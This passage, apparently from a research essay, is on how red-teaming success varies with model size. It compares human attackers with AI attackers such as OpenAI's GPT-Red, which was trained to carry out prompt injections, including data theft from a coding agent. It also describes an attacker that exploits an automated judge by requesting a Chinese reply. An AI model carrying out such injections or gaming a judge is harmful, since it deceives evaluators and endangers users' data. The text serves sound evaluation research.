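A team that used only Vicuna as the attacker would report that larger models are much safer, while one that used only the strongest attacker would report almost no difference. This is partly because the strongest attacker's success rate is close to 100%, where percentages have little room to change. But the results also differ in log-odds, where success falls by about 2.7 for Vicuna and 0.7 for the strongest attacker.

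A fixed group of people could succeed less often against larger models for the same reason. The larger model may be too capable for them, while a more capable attacker would still succeed. The decline would be accurate for similar people, but it would be weak evidence of the model's resistance to experts or to attackers who use AI. A flat trend like the one HarmBench found within model families could mean that the attackers were strong enough for every size.

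A growing capability gap does not by itself explain Anthropic's 2022 results. The plain and prompted models presumably also became more capable as they grew, yet their harmlessness scores stayed flat. The gap may matter only when training has made a model resistant, because an attacker needs little skill to get harmful responses from a model that gives them readily.

### GPT-Red and the value of reading replies

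In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a much stronger attacker that it had trained starting from GPT-5.5 (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker earned rewards for making defending models fail. The defenders trained at the same time and earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which means planting instructions that conflict with those the model should follow.

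One experiment with a different attacker separates the effect of adaptation from the effect of the number of tries, which is difficult to do with people. The researchers gave an internal model, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, the same number of queries to the target in two conditions. In one, each attack was an independent attempt. In the other, the attacker saw the result of each query before writing the next attack. Success rose with the number of queries in both, but it was higher when the attacker could learn from the results, and this advantage grew with more queries.

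Researchers could use the same test to compare model sizes by running an attacker in both conditions against every size and measuring how much it gains from reading replies. If it gains far more on the large model than on the small one, a fixed attack set probably understates the large model's vulnerability to adaptive attacks. The attacker's gain may still differ from a person's, because the attacker can receive information that people don't usually see, such as the target's token probabilities and feedback from AI judges.

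Attackers also succeeded more often after more training. Wallace and colleagues saved versions of an attacker and its defender during a training run and tested them against one another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender. Researchers therefore need to report the exact version of the attacker with each success rate. A team that upgrades its attacker partway through a study has the same problem as a team whose crowd of red-teamers has improved with practice.

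An attacker's success also depends on which defenders it trained against. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of tactics. In a separate run, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. An attacker trained only on a small model may do badly on a large one because the large model is unfamiliar, even if the two are equally resistant.

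An AI attacker's effort can also vary. GPT-Red tended to query the target more often than GPT-5.5 did, although it also succeeded more often with the same number of queries. It could choose when to submit its final attack, so it might stop sooner on an easy target. Researchers should therefore log its queries as they would a person's tries.

In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each worked on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They could apply what they learned on one task to the others and choose which to attack next. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This setup is closer to how people work, but it brings back the practice effects that starting fresh on each task avoids.

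### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The comparison used an internal copy of the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target.

The paper also reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could query the target first, though not as well as GPT-Red. Part of the difference between GPT-Red and people may therefore come from how many attempts each made before the one that counted.

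GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, while the contest's entrants had no comparable preparation. The 13% is also ambiguous, because the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios and the paper describes the same comparison as average attack success. If it is an average over human attacks, it doesn't show how many scenarios at least one person could solve. Those two figures can differ greatly, as the success rates of the group and its individual members did in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

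Wallace and colleagues do not claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general. They note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn conversations and on getting around refusals of harmful requests, the kinds of attack that workers in Anthropic's 2022 study attempted. OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teamers.

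GPT-Red would also be a poor measure for comparing GPT-5.6 with earlier models. In the copied contest, its success rate fell with each successive model, to below 4% on GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and had trained some of the earlier models on attacks from its predecessors. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol just 0.05% of the time. In tests using attacks and scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers had held out some of those attacks because they were the most successful, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the difference.

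The same problem would arise in a size comparison if developers trained the large model, but not the small one, on an attacker's output. The large model would look more resistant to that attacker than it is to others. An AI attacker used as a check should have had no part in training any of the targets.

### Why the curve may not apply to people

MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, but attacking also takes other skills. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and was then trained mainly in attacking. It became a far better attacker, though its MMLU-Pro score probably changed little. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was related to performance on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, so understanding people and persuasion may matter more than a high overall score, and a crowdworker who can't answer the physics questions may still be very good at persuading a model.

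The assumed human score of 0.898 has no source in the paper, and the predictions depend heavily on it. For a target that scores 0.95, the curve with the plus sign gives 13% success if people score 0.80 and 69% if they score 0.95. People may also become better attackers while models improve, by sharing methods or using AI tools, so a fixed score may not stay accurate for long.

Differences in safety training are another difficulty. The study provides fairly direct evidence that better attackers succeed more, because the target's training stays the same when different attackers try it. But the prediction that people will fail against future models requires comparing different targets, whose developers trained them differently.

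Predicted success for an attacker of equal capability ranges from 18% to 95% across the 23 targets. On the overall curve, raising a target's score from 0.60 to 0.95 changes the log-odds of success by about as much. If developers give their more capable models better safety training, some of the apparent effect of capability will come from that training. The study could separate the two effects better by using a series of targets that differ in size but have the same safety training.

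### Adding AI attackers to a human comparison

Researchers can give at least two AI attackers, one weak and one strong, the same goals as the human red-teamers and the same number of tries against each model size. They should save the attackers' weights if they can, because a company may update or withdraw a model it hosts. Repeating each run several times shows how much of a difference in results is due to luck. OpenAI ran each attacker three times in its ten-task test.

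The combination of results can suggest an explanation for the human trend:

| Human success as size grows | Weak AI attacker | Strong AI attacker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Flat | Larger models have outgrown weaker attackers |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Larger models resist a wide range of attackers better |
| Falls | Flat | Flat | People gave up sooner or made milder requests on larger models |
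| Flat | Falls | Falls | People tried harder or found better tactics on larger models |

These explanations still need checking against the transcripts. In the third row, for example, people may have relied on a tactic that the AI attackers never use and that larger models have learned to refuse. If so, the human transcripts would show people persisting with that tactic rather than stopping early or softening their requests.

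Researchers should also read a sample of the AI attackers' successes at every size, because an attacker may exploit the judge instead of the model. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the target had instructions not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automated judge counted as a violation. If larger models are better at fulfilling such requests, they will look more vulnerable than they are.

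If the strong attacker succeeds on nearly every goal at every model size, researchers should report success after fewer tries or add harder goals until the rates are low enough to show any difference between sizes.
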